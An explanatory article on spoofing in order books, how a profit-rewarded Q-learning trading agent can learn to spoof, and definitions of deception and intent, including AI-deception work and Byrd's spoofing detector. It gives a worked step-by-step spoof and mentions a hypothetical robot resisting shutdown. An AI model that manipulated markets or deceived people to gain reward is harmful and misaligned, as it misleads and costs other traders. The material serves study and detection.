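# Learning not to spoof: reinforcement learning agents and deceptive signalling

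## Order books, spoofing and reinforcement learning

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places orders it does not want filled, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring in more reward. A trading agent's only reward may be profit. Can such an agent learn to deceive other traders without being told to, and can its developers train it not to? *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) reported that a profit-seeking agent in a simulated stock market did learn to spoof.

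### The order book

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a set quantity at a stated price or better. It waits until another trader fills it or its owner cancels it. A market order is an instruction to buy or sell immediately at the best available price. The exchange keeps all the waiting limit orders in a visible list called the order book. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015) cites a 2009 estimate that more than half of the world's financial markets use an electronic order book of this kind.

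Here is a small invented book for a stock called ABC.

| Price | Shares waiting to buy | Shares waiting to sell |
|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | | 300 |
| $10.03 | | 400 |
| $10.02 | | 500 |
| $10.00 | 300 | |
| $9.99 | 400 | |
| $9.98 | 300 | |

The best bid is the highest price that a waiting buyer offers, here $10.00. The best ask is the lowest price that a waiting seller will accept, here $10.02. The spread is the gap between them, here two cents. A market order to buy 200 shares fills at $10.02. A market order to buy 700 shares takes all 500 at $10.02 and then 200 more at $10.03. This is because trades happen at the prices of the waiting orders and a big order has to reach further into the book, as *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) explains.

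A patient buyer can instead post a limit order at $10.00 and join the queue behind the 300 shares already there. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) describes how a limit order may get a better price than a market order but may also never trade. A trader can cancel a limit order at any time before it fills. Markets could hardly work otherwise, since traders need to be able to withdraw offers based on outdated information.

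Everyone can see the book, so traders use it to forecast prices. Gould and Bonart tested how well this works on ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, using data from all of 2014. They used the volume imbalance at the best prices as their predictor. This is the number of shares waiting at the best bid minus the number waiting at the best ask, divided by the sum of the two. It runs from −1 (nearly all sellers) to 1 (nearly all buyers). In the ABC book it is (300 − 500) / 800, or −0.25, a mild sign of selling pressure. Gould and Bonart fitted a curve from this number to the direction of the next price move and tested it on held-back data. The curve improved on a model that ignored the book by roughly 50 to 60% for low-priced stocks, where the minimum price step of one cent is large relative to the price, and by 10 to 30% for high-priced ones.

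The order book therefore contains useful information, and traders have good reason to predict prices from it. But because these traders (book-reading traders for short) rely on the book, anyone who can make it look different from what it is can mislead them.

### One spoof, step by step

Byrd sets out the basic manoeuvre in five steps. They are easiest to follow with the ABC book and some invented numbers.

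1. **Buy.** The spoofer sends a market order for 200 shares and pays $10.02 for each, $2,004 in all. This leaves 1,000 shares waiting on each side of the book, so the volume imbalance across all the prices shown is zero.
2. **Place the spoof orders.** The spoofer bids for 4,000 shares at $9.99, one cent below the best bid. Now 5,000 shares are waiting to buy and 1,000 to sell, and the imbalance jumps to 4,000 / 6,000, or 0.67.
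3. **Wait.** Book-reading traders see what looks like heavy demand and expect the price to rise. Those with shares on offer cancel and ask for $10.08 or more. A would-be buyer who is afraid of missing the rise bids $10.03 for 200 shares, finds no seller, and goes up to $10.06.
4. **Keep up.** As the best bid climbs, the spoofer cancels its own bids and enters them again one cent below it, ending at $10.05. Somebody else's order always stands in front.
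5. **Sell and cancel.** The spoofer sells its 200 shares with a market order. They go to the buyer at $10.06, for $2,012. The spoofer then cancels its bids for 4,000 shares.

With the large bids gone, the best bid is back at $10.00. The spoofer has made $8 before fees. Without the middle steps, it would have sold at the best bid of $10.00 and lost $4. The $8 comes from the buyer at $10.06, who could have bought the same 200 shares at $10.02 before the spoof orders appeared. The trader who sold to the spoofer in the first step got the price it was asking and is no worse off.

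Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, found the same division between traders whom spoofing hurt and traders it didn't, this time in a simulated market. Some traders predicted prices from the order book and others ignored it. The spoofer kept a bid for 200 units one price step below the best bid, while everyone else traded one unit at a time. Prices rose, the traders who used the book earned less, and those who ignored it earned more, but their gains were smaller than the others' losses. The spoofer benefited slightly. Its strategy of buying low, waiting and selling was already profitable without the spoof. Adding the spoof raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in a market with 28 other traders and from 46.3 to 50.5 in one with 65.

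Even that was under conditions that favoured the spoofer, because Wang and Wellman let it replace its orders before anyone else could arrive, so nobody could fill them. A real spoofer risks having its orders filled. Suppose that in the ABC example a market order to sell 500 shares arrives just before the last step. It fills the 200-share bid at $10.06 and then sells 300 shares to the spoofer at $10.05. If the spoofer has to sell those at $10.00, it loses $15, nearly twice the profit it was hoping to make.

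This is why spoof orders tend to sit a little way behind the best price. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, studied the trade-off with order data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The closer an order is to the best price, the more it influences where the price goes next, but the more likely it is to fill. In their model, orders of $50,000 or more within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price had the largest effect, and an order did not have to be at the best price to have an effect. Distance also affects which traders a spoof can deceive. The measure that Gould and Bonart tested counts only the shares at the best bid and best ask, so a trader relying on it alone would not have reacted to 4,000 shares at $9.99. The spoof above works on traders who look deeper into the book.

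Spoofing is often discussed alongside two related practices, layering and quote stuffing. *Potential Manipulation Report*, which the US brokerage regulator FINRA prepares monthly for the firms it oversees, describes layering as placing several misleading orders at different prices on one side of the book, trading on the other side and then cancelling the misleading orders. In quote stuffing, a trader floods the market with orders, changes and cancellations to slow other traders down and hide its own strategy.

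### How an agent learns from reward

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning agent's task as a Markov decision process, with states, actions and rewards. A state describes the agent's situation, such as "holds 200 shares, has no open orders". An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as selling or placing a bid. After each action the agent receives a reward and enters a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible new state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

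The agent tries to get the largest total reward over time, giving less weight to later rewards. The discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, a dollar on the next step is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar two steps away is worth 81 cents. A low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. Spoofing takes several steps to make a profit, so an agent with γ = 0 would have no reason to place the spoof bids.

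The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent expects from taking that action there. It has two parts, the reward that comes immediately and the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here s is the state, a the action and R the immediate reward. P is the probability of landing in state s′, and V is the value of that state. An agent with all the probabilities could compute the Q-values directly, but a trading agent lacks them because they depend on how everyone else in the market will react.

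Q-learning, which Byrd calls probably the most common of the methods that do without a model of the environment, gets around this by estimating Q-values from experience. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects a single entry:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

The reward just received is r, and the term with "max" is the highest estimate in the table for any action a′ available in the new state. The bracket is the difference between the agent's new estimate of the step's value and its old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent adds to its old estimate.

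Suppose an agent holds the 200 ABC shares it bought at $10.02. Every estimate in its table starts at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Its reward is the profit or loss in dollars when it sells, which ends the round. By chance it places the large bids, and the price goes up. This brings no reward, and the estimates for the new state are still zero, so the table doesn't change. Then, again by chance, it sells and makes $8. The estimate for selling in that state rises to 0 + 0.5 × (8 − 0) = 4.

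In the next round the agent happens to place the bids again. The immediate reward is still zero, but the new state now contains an action with an estimate of 4, and so the update for placing the bids is

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 4 − 0) = 1.8.

Placing the bids now has a positive estimated value because it leads to the sale, even though the bids earn nothing themselves. If the rounds keep going the same way, the estimate for the sale approaches 8 and the estimate for the bids approaches 7.2. An agent that instead sells immediately at $10.00 takes the $4 loss, and the same rule gives that action an estimate of −2 after one attempt.

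This randomness is called exploration, and the agent needs it because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries. In one common scheme, the agent chooses a random action a fixed share of the time. In another, Boltzmann exploration, the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its Q-value. After three rounds, two that began with the bids and one in which it sold immediately, the agent estimates the value of placing the bids at 1.8 and of selling immediately at −2. Under Boltzmann exploration, it is already about 45 times as likely to place the bids.

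### What a reward for profit leaves out

This arithmetic does not depend on how the agent made its $8, and would be the same if the agent had correctly guessed a company's results. The update rule has no term for the buyer who overpaid or for what that buyer believed. Other traders are part of the environment, and their reactions reach the agent only as a tendency for some states to follow others. An agent can therefore exploit other people's beliefs without having any representation of people or beliefs. It only needs to have tried large bids often enough to learn that the price tends to be higher after them.

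Removing or penalising a single action would not single out spoofing, because each action involved is also part of ordinary trading. Traders routinely buy, sell, bid below the best price and cancel orders. Byrd illustrates this with two sequences built from the same eight moves, so a penalty on any one move would apply equally to both. In the first, the agent buys, places three bids, sells, and cancels the three bids, which looks like spoofing. In the second, it places a bid, cancels it, sells, places two bids, buys, and cancels the two bids. This does not look like spoofing, because the agent has no bids waiting to prop up the price when it sells, and when it buys, its own bids can only raise the price it pays.

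Developers can steer a learning agent away from some harms that a program can measure immediately. For example, they can reduce a trading agent's reward when its returns swing too widely, or stop a walking robot from trying movements that would tip it over. Spoofing is harder to prevent because US law defines it by the intent to cancel an order before anyone fills it, and the order record shows the cancellation but not the intent. A cruder rule, such as a ban on selling within a second of cancelling a large bid, would catch an honest trader who had changed their mind about the stock and miss a spoofer who waited two seconds.

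People who have tried to separate spoofing from legitimate trading have had the same trouble. When the US futures regulator, the CFTC, prepared guidance on spoofing and two other practices, a trade association objected that the new prohibitions covered legitimate trading that was "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned conduct unless one looked at intent (*Antidisruptive Practices Authority*, 2013). For spoofing, the regulator's answer was to consider the market context and the person's pattern of activity, as quoted in a court document in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*. An experienced official can make that judgement case by case, but a programmer cannot turn it into a line of code.

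An order's appearance also reveals little about whether it is a spoof. Fabre and Challet ran their model over 8.6 million large orders placed on Coinbase in four days of December 2024, and calculated that 31% of them would have helped somebody trading on the other side of the book. This is an estimate of how many orders could have worked as spoofs, not a count of actual spoofs. The data carried no trader identities, so Fabre and Challet could not link an order to a sale by the same person. They also point out that market makers (firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell) routinely place rows of orders at several prices, which is the typical mark of layering.

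Byrd writes that there are examples of spoofing "but no programmable definition". Regulators have prosecuted cases, and a researcher with a simulated market can write a trader that spoofs on purpose and record everything it does. A program can be trained on such examples to estimate how closely a new sequence of orders resembles spoofing, and a developer can use that estimate to steer an agent during training. The agent then learns to avoid whatever the program identifies as spoofing, which may not be the same as actual spoofing.

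## What makes a signal deceptive, and why receivers still believe it

Whether a Q-learning trader can deceive anyone depends on the definition of deception. The traditional definition requires a deceiver who intends to cause a false belief, and an agent that only keeps a table of expected rewards does not obviously intend anything. Biologists and philosophers have had the same difficulty with fireflies and butterflies, which mislead predators and prey without planning to. Much of the work on this problem uses the sender-receiver game, a simple model that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969.

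### Signals between parties with different interests

In a sender-receiver game, the sender knows something about the world that the receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a signal, the receiver sees it and chooses an action, and the payoffs to both depend on that action and the state of the world. Signals have no fixed meaning, so what a receiver can learn from one depends on when the sender tends to send it. The game is in equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

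If the sender and receiver want the same thing, signals can reveal everything the sender knows in equilibrium. No equilibrium leaves either side better off than if the sender had sent random signals when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Both results are in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when the sender's and receiver's interests partly align, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Suppose an analyst knows how good a company is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An investor wants to estimate that number as closely as possible, while the analyst wants the estimate to come out 0.1 too high. If the investor took the analyst's numbers at face value, the analyst would add 0.1 to all of them, so the investor cannot trust exact numbers.

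The analyst can honestly send two vaguer messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The investor responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. When the truth is exactly 0.3, the analyst wants the investor to estimate 0.4, which is halfway between those responses, and so has no preference between the messages. The analyst prefers the low message when the truth is below 0.3 and the high message when it is above, so both are honest. If each side's loss is the squared difference between the investor's estimate and the estimate that side wants, the analyst can use at most two ranges. An analyst who wanted to exaggerate by only 0.05 could use three, and one who wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more could communicate nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium.

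In a market, the sender is whoever places a large bid, the hidden fact is whether they want to buy, and the receiver is a trader who reads the order book. The spoofer's interests are opposed to those of the traders it misleads. If only spoofers placed large bids, traders would ignore those bids. But many large bids come from people who do want to buy and who must reveal their demand by posting an order to get it filled. Spoofers exploit the credibility that these genuine orders give to large bids.

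### Deception without intention

In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defines deception in a way that doesn't require the sender to have a mind. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender systematically sends such misinformation and benefits from it at the receiver's expense. These probabilities need not be anyone's conscious beliefs, and Skyrms discusses bacteria as senders and receivers.

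To apply this to spoofing, imagine 100 moments in a market. Real buyers fill the book with large bids in 15 of them, a spoofer makes the book look the same in 5, and the book is balanced in the other 80. A trader who knows these frequencies puts the probability of heavy demand at 15% before looking at the book. On seeing a buy-heavy book, the trader raises that to 75%, because real buyers account for 15 of the 20 buy-heavy moments. If a spoofer placed the bids, the signal has moved the trader's estimate a long way in the wrong direction, to the spoofer's benefit and at the trader's expense.

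A Q-learning trader can meet this definition. It first places large bids by chance, and misleading someone once is not systematic. The misinformation becomes systematic once the trader's Q-values make these bids its usual choice, and the definition requires nothing more of the agent.

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept Skyrms's general idea but argue that he got the details wrong. Their first example is a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from a third to a half. One of those two is empty, so the probability of a false state has gone up. Under Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, even though you have only learned something true. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal is misleading only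 if it makes your probabilities less accurate as a whole.

Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit. They think the benefit has to explain why the sender keeps sending the signal, but Skyrms compares what the sender gets with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, and the sender would have earned 0 if the receiver had known the truth, so it benefits by Skyrms's measure. But it could have earned 12 with a different signal that left the receiver's probabilities unchanged. Sending the misleading signal therefore looks like a mistake, and any process that favours successful signals would make it rarer.

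This correction makes the definition fit reinforcement learning better, because the Q-learning update is such a process. In the ABC example, the value of placing the spoof bids rose towards 7.2 because other traders reacted to them and the sale then made $8. If the bids had misled nobody, that value would not have risen, and the agent would have had no reason to keep placing them. A researcher with access to the training record could check whether this happened.

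Fallis and Lewis would drop the requirement that the receiver lose anything, because people tell white lies for the listener's own good, and because the listener's loss doesn't explain why a signal is sent. On their view, a spoof is still deceptive even if good news arrives a minute later and the misled buyer makes money. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, makes a different objection to Skyrms's definition, that it counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

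Mimicry is a problem for their own account. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Suppose the males have adapted, so that their response reflects how often the signal comes from a predator. The signal then rules out only the possibility that no female of either kind is nearby, much as the empty cup ruled out one hiding place. Fallis and Lewis concluded that such a signal is sneaky but not deceptive.

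By the same reasoning, a spoof would stop being deceptive once traders knew how common spoofs were. In the 100 moments above, seeing the large bids rules out the 80 balanced moments but leaves real demand three times as common as spoofing, just as it was before the trader looked at the book. Fallis and Lewis have since changed their minds about mimicry, and their *Animal deception and the content of signals* gives a new account of what signals mean, under which the mimic's victim is misled.

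A trader who reads the order book profits or loses depending on whether the demand is real. If it isn't, the presence of a spoofer makes no difference to the trader. The spoof raised the probability the trader should assign to real demand from 15% to 75% when there was none, so it misleads even a trader who knows the odds.

### A test for intention

Other researchers have kept intention in the definition and looked for a way to find it in behaviour. The computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors did this in 2023, in *Honesty is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate their definition. A sender deceives a target about a claim if:

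- the sender intentionally causes the target's decision,
- the target falsely believes the claim, and
- the sender does not believe it.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. The target believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that the claim was false. The buyer that bid $10.06 for ABC shares meets this condition because it acted as though the demand were real, and would have waited for a lower price had it known about the spoofer.

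Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It can defend or retreat. Its enemy sees what it does, and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for doing what suits it, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak army gets 1 if it retreats, because the enemy attacks, and 2 if it defends, because the enemy knows that nine out of ten defenders are strong and so attacks none of them. The weak army that defends deceives its enemy intentionally, because it would retreat and get 3 if the enemy were certain not to attack.

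Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this idea of intention in full. An agent intends an outcome if, were some other action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome, that other action would be just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. Means to an end also count as intended. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on. In symbols, an agent following policy π intends an outcome if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

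expected reward of π ≤ expected reward of π′, with the outcome fixed as π would have made it.

An outcome qualifies only if it is needed to make this true, which keeps out side effects like Alice's car.

In the ABC example, the agent makes $8 if it places the spoof bids and loses $4 if it sells immediately. If the price were certain to rise to $10.06 with or without the bids, the agent could make $8 without them and would have no reason to place them. It therefore intended the price rise, and the buyer's decision that produced it. The definition concerns what the target decides, so the agent can meet it without representing anyone's beliefs. An agent with no beliefs also meets the last condition, because it does not believe that the demand is real.

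This suggests testing whether the agent would still place the order if nobody's beliefs responded to it. Someone who wants 4,000 ABC shares would, and would prefer that nobody reacted, since a reaction would raise the price they pay. The spoofer would have no reason to, because without a reaction it loses $4 whether or not it places the bids. A researcher can run this test in a simulated market by replacing the traders who read the order book with traders who ignore it, retraining the agent and checking whether the large bids disappear.

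The retraining matters because an agent with a finished Q-table may keep placing the bids only because nothing updates the table. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case from the video game CoinRun, in which an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it still ran on to the end. By the behavioural version of the test, the agent did not intend to get the coin, although its reward had depended only on the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course. A test of a finished agent therefore shows only what it learned, and the agent has to be retrained to find out what its reward encourages.

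The test does not establish deception by itself. A buyer may post a visible bid to attract sellers and would not post it if nobody reacted, but the demand is real and nobody forms a false belief. The test can also miss mixed motives. Suppose the exchange pays firms $15 for displaying large bids, so the spoofing agent now makes $23 with the bids. If nobody reacted to them, it would make $11 with the bids and lose $4 without them, so it would place them anyway and the test would miss the deception.

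Ward and colleagues' full definition handles this case because it allows an agent to intend several outcomes together. Without the bids, the agent would make $8 if only the price rise were guaranteed and $11 if only the payment were. Both would have to be guaranteed to match the $23, so the agent intended both.

Changing one thing in an experiment without changing others is also hard. Ward and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user asked GPT-4 to translate instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. The extra sentence likely made the request look more dangerous, but a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Similarly, replacing the book-reading traders in a simulated market changes more than their beliefs. It can also alter the spread and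 the chance that an order fills, and either change might lead the agent to stop bidding.

A learned spoof can thus be deceptive whether or not the definition requires intention. Neither result settles whether a court would find intent or whether anyone is to blame.

### Why it pays to keep believing

If traders know that spoofers exist, why don't they stop reading the book? Suppose that a trader who follows a buy-heavy book gains 2 if the demand is real and loses 3 if it is spoofed. If a share p of buy-heavy books are spoofed, the average result of following is

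2 × (1 − p) − 3 × p = 2 − 5p.

This is positive as long as p is below 0.4, so following the book is profitable on average while fewer than 40% of the signals are spoofs, even though each spoof costs more than each real signal earns. In the 100 moments above, 5 of the 20 buy-heavy books were spoofed. A trader who followed all 20 would gain 30 from the real ones and lose 15 to the spoofer, ending up 15 better off than a trader who ignored them. With the same 15 real signals, following would stop being profitable once there were 10 spoofs.

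The trader in this example can know exactly how common spoofs are and still misjudge a particular order, because it cannot tell which orders are spoofs. It also doesn't need to identify past spoofs, only to notice whether reading the order book makes money overall.

Sahbane and colleagues built a game with the same property. The sender knows which of three numbers came up, and the target has to guess it. In one round out of ten, the sender has a reason to lie. A target that always follows the signal is right 90% of the time, compared with a third of the time if it guesses, so its best strategy is to keep following the signal even though it knows the signal is sometimes false.

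The 40% threshold also limits spoofers. Above it, traders stop following large bids and spoofing stops being profitable. Below it, each extra spoof makes the signal slightly less reliable, but most of the harm falls on other traders who rely on the order book. An agent rewarded only for its own profit has no reason to take that harm into account. Spoofing is therefore likely to make the order book less useful without making it worthless.

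### Traders who adapt

Wang and Wellman tested whether traders would keep using an order book that contained spoof orders. In the 2021 version of their study, written with two co-authors, traders in a simulated market chose among eleven strategies. Seven ignored the order book. The other four used recent orders to estimate how likely an order at each price was to trade, and chose the price with the best expected profit. Large unfilled bids make a low bid look unlikely to trade and a high asking price look likely to, so spoof bids lead traders using these four strategies to bid and ask higher prices.

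The simulations covered nine kinds of market, combining small, medium or large shocks to the asset's value with low, medium or high noise in what each trader knew about that value. Each kind included one market with 28 traders and one with 65. For each of these 18 markets, Wang and Wellman looked for equilibria, meaning mixes of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching to another of the eleven. They did this once without a spoofer and once with the same spoofer as in the 2017 version.

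Without a spoofer, some traders read the book in 16 of the 18 versions. With the spoofer, some still did in at least one equilibrium of 14 versions. The share of traders who read the book usually fell, though in one version it rose from 87% to 97%. Here are five of the nine kinds of market, with 65 traders. A range or an "or" means there was more than one equilibrium. The surplus is the traders' total gain from trading, at most about 43,500.

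| Shocks to value | Noise in traders' information | Book-reading share, no spoofer | Book-reading share, spoofer | Surplus, no spoofer | Surplus, spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Little | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
| Small | A lot | 94% | 74–80% | 42,946 | 43,061–43,103 |
| Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| Large | Little | 37% | 0% or 29% | 42,455 | 39,502 or 41,815 |
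| Large | Medium | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |

Spoofing cost traders little where they kept using the order book, often less than 1% of the surplus. Losses of 5% or more came in markets where traders stopped using it. The spoof orders misled no one there, so the losses came from trading without the book's information.

Information from the order book was usually worth having even when some of it was false. In the 28-trader market with small shocks and little noise, the surplus was 18,076 with a spoofer and 78% of traders reading the book, compared with 16,929 with no spoofer and no book-reading strategies available. But in the 65-trader markets with a lot of noise and either small or large shocks, traders did slightly better when nobody could use the book.

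The mix of traders also affected how long a spoof worked. In the 2017 version of the study, Wang and Wellman found that when most traders read the order book, the gap between spoofed and unspoofed prices kept growing through the trading period. Each misled trader submitted an order at a higher price, which the others took as further evidence of demand. When most traders ignored the book, their orders pulled prices back and the effect faded.

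Traders can also change how they read the order book. Wang and Wellman tried a strategy that ignores the orders at one chosen price level. Ignoring a level behind the best prices did little harm when nobody was spoofing, because most of the useful information was in the best bid and ask. But a spoofer can move its orders to another level. An exchange could instead hide some levels from everyone.

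These results support the first half of the argument from the 40% example, that it can be worthwhile to keep using a signal that is sometimes false. They do not test the second half, that spoofing limits itself, because the spoofer followed a fixed script and did not decide how often to spoof. The equilibria are also approximate, because Wang and Wellman estimated them from smaller games with four or five players. A trader might also have gained by switching to a strategy outside the eleven.

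### Robots that evolved to hide food

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes an experiment in which simulated senders and receivers evolved together. Groups of ten robots shared an arena with a food source and a poison source. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could emit blue light, which the others could see. Thirty-three "genes" fixed how each robot responded to what it sensed, so the robots did no reinforcement learning, or any other learning, during their lives. The researchers selected the best-scoring 20% of 1,000 robots, recombined and mutated their genes to make the next generation, and repeated this for 500 generations in 20 separate populations.

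At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food and staying near it, more of the light came from near the food, and robots that moved towards light found food faster. This was bad for the robots already there, since only eight could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away. Robots that emitted less light near food scored better and left more descendants. The information in the light peaked in generation 16 and then fell sharply for about 30 generations.

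The robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end. As more robots hid the food, the light became less informative and the robots responded to it less. A robot that flashed near food therefore lost less by doing so, and the pressure to hide the food weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never emitted light near food, but 11.2% emitted it there more than half the time.

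The robots withheld true information rather than adding false information as a spoofer does, and by Fallis and Lewis's standard, withholding alone is not deception. But the incentives are similar. Hiding the food helped a robot only to the extent that other robots followed the light, just as spoofing is profitable only to the extent that traders follow the order book. In both cases, as receivers respond less to the signal, senders gain less by manipulating it, which helps preserve the information it still carries.

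It is less certain that agents trained by reward would settle at a similar balance, because random mutation kept reintroducing robots that flashed near food. To test this effect, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its original value for the second half of a run. Light emission near food fell by a third, but the information in the light and the robots' attraction to it did not change significantly, because the robots had also become better at finding food and more of them gathered around it.

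## An experiment in which a profit-seeking trader learned to spoof

Unlike the robots that hid food, which inherited their behaviour, a Q-learning trader has to find its own strategy from the profits and losses of the trades it tries. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd imagined a developer who builds such a trader in good faith, lets it place and cancel orders like any other trader, and hopes it will find a way to make money. He wanted to know whether it might learn to spoof without the developer intending it.

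He first wrote a program that spoofs on purpose and checked that spoofing was profitable in his simulated market. Then he trained a spoofing detector on that program's orders. Finally, he let an agent learn for itself, once without the means to spoof and once with them.

### The simulated market

The experiment needed a simulated market because public trading data do not show which orders came from the same trader, and the traders in a recording cannot react to a new order. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) had introduced an open-source simulator that solves both problems. Its traders are separate programs that send messages to a simulated exchange, and each message takes time to arrive. Byrd filled this market with 1,010 traders of three kinds, plus the one he was testing.

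Five hundred of the traders were zero-intelligence agents, which place orders at random prices around their own estimate of what the stock is worth. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (Byrd, 2019) describes a common version. Each time the agent becomes active, it cancels its old order and is equally likely to buy or sell. If it is buying, values one more share at $99.80 and draws a random margin of 25 cents, it bids $99.55.

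Another 500 were value traders, which compare the market price with their own estimate of the stock's value and trade on the difference. In simulations of this kind, each trader bases its estimate on an imprecise observation of a hidden "fundamental value", a series of prices that the computer generates independently of the trading. Without something like it, nothing would make a stock trade near $5 rather than $5,000. The fundamental value also limits what a spoofer can do, because trading cannot move it and the traders who rely on it keep pulling the price back towards it.

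The last ten were book-reading traders, which have no information about the fundamental value and predict prices from the order book alone. As Byrd, Hybinette and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies*, such a trader adds up the shares waiting near the best prices and calculates what fraction are on the buying side. In that study, it looked ten price levels deep and bought when the fraction passed 67%, which means about twice as many shares were waiting to buy as to sell. It closed the position when the fraction fell 8.5 percentage points from its peak. In the ABC example, the spoof bids raised the fraction from 50% to 83%, so this trader would have bought.

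Messages from the trader under test reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while those from the book-reading traders took between 21 and 399 microseconds, at least 600 times as long. This speed advantage makes it easier to withdraw a spoof order before anyone fills it.

### The scripted spoofer

Byrd's first spoofer followed the five steps described earlier. It watched prices for a while before its first purchase. It then bought only if it expected to pay no more than the midpoint between the lowest and highest best asks it had seen, and no more than it had paid for its previous purchase.

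He tried 48 combinations of bid size and distance from the best price, running each for 20 simulated days. He also ran the same program for 200 days in an "honest" mode without the spoof bids. Spoofing was profitable whatever the settings, averaging $88,985 a day. Small bids drew less reaction from the book-reading traders and earned less. Moving the bids anywhere between three and eight steps behind the market made no difference. This would be expected if the book-reading traders looked ten levels deep, as in the 2020 study, because they would have given every bid in that range the same weight.

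### Building the detector

Byrd needed the detector so that he could check whether a learning agent was spoofing, and later steer an agent away from it. He recorded every order and cancellation each trader sent, and cut each trader's day into sequences of 20 actions. He labelled a sequence as spoofing if it came from the scripted spoofer with its spoof bids switched on, and labelled all others, including those from the spoofer's honest mode, as not spoofing. This gave him 2,611,707 sequences, of which 84,666, or about 3.2%, were spoofing.

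He trained neural networks on 64% of the sequences, used 16% for validation and kept 20% for the final test. Spoofing was so rare in the data that a network could have scored well by never reporting it, so he repeated the spoofing examples during training.

For each action, he knew the type (placing or cancelling an order), the direction (buying or selling), the order's price relative to the best prices, and its size. He trained one kind of network on different subsets of these features. The test set contained about 16,900 spoofing sequences and 505,400 others.

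| Information given to the network | Spoofing sequences missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 15,537 | 0 |
| Price | 7,055 | 294,816 |
| Direction | 18 | 3,411 |
| Type | 18 | 556 |
| Type and direction | 4 | 88 |

Adding price or size to type and direction did not help, so Byrd used only type and direction. He then compared six kinds of network on those two inputs, including a simple feedforward network and several recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. None missed more than six spoofing sequences or raised more than 125 false alarms. He chose a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns within the sequence. It missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alarms.

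These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the same scripted program produced the spoofing in both the training and test data. Byrd also shuffled the sequences before dividing them, so sequences from the same spoofer's day could appear in both sets. The test shows that the network could recognise this program among the other traders in this market, but not how well it would recognise a spoofer with a different method.

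The final detector receives only four kinds of event: an order to buy, an order to sell, a cancelled order to buy and a cancelled order to sell. It cannot distinguish a bid for 4,000 shares from a bid for four. If an investor buys some ABC shares, bids for more at a lower price, hears bad news, sells the shares and cancels the bids, the detector receives the same events in the same order as it would from a spoofer. The market contained no investors of this kind, and no market makers, so the low number of false alarms is little evidence of how the detector would treat them.

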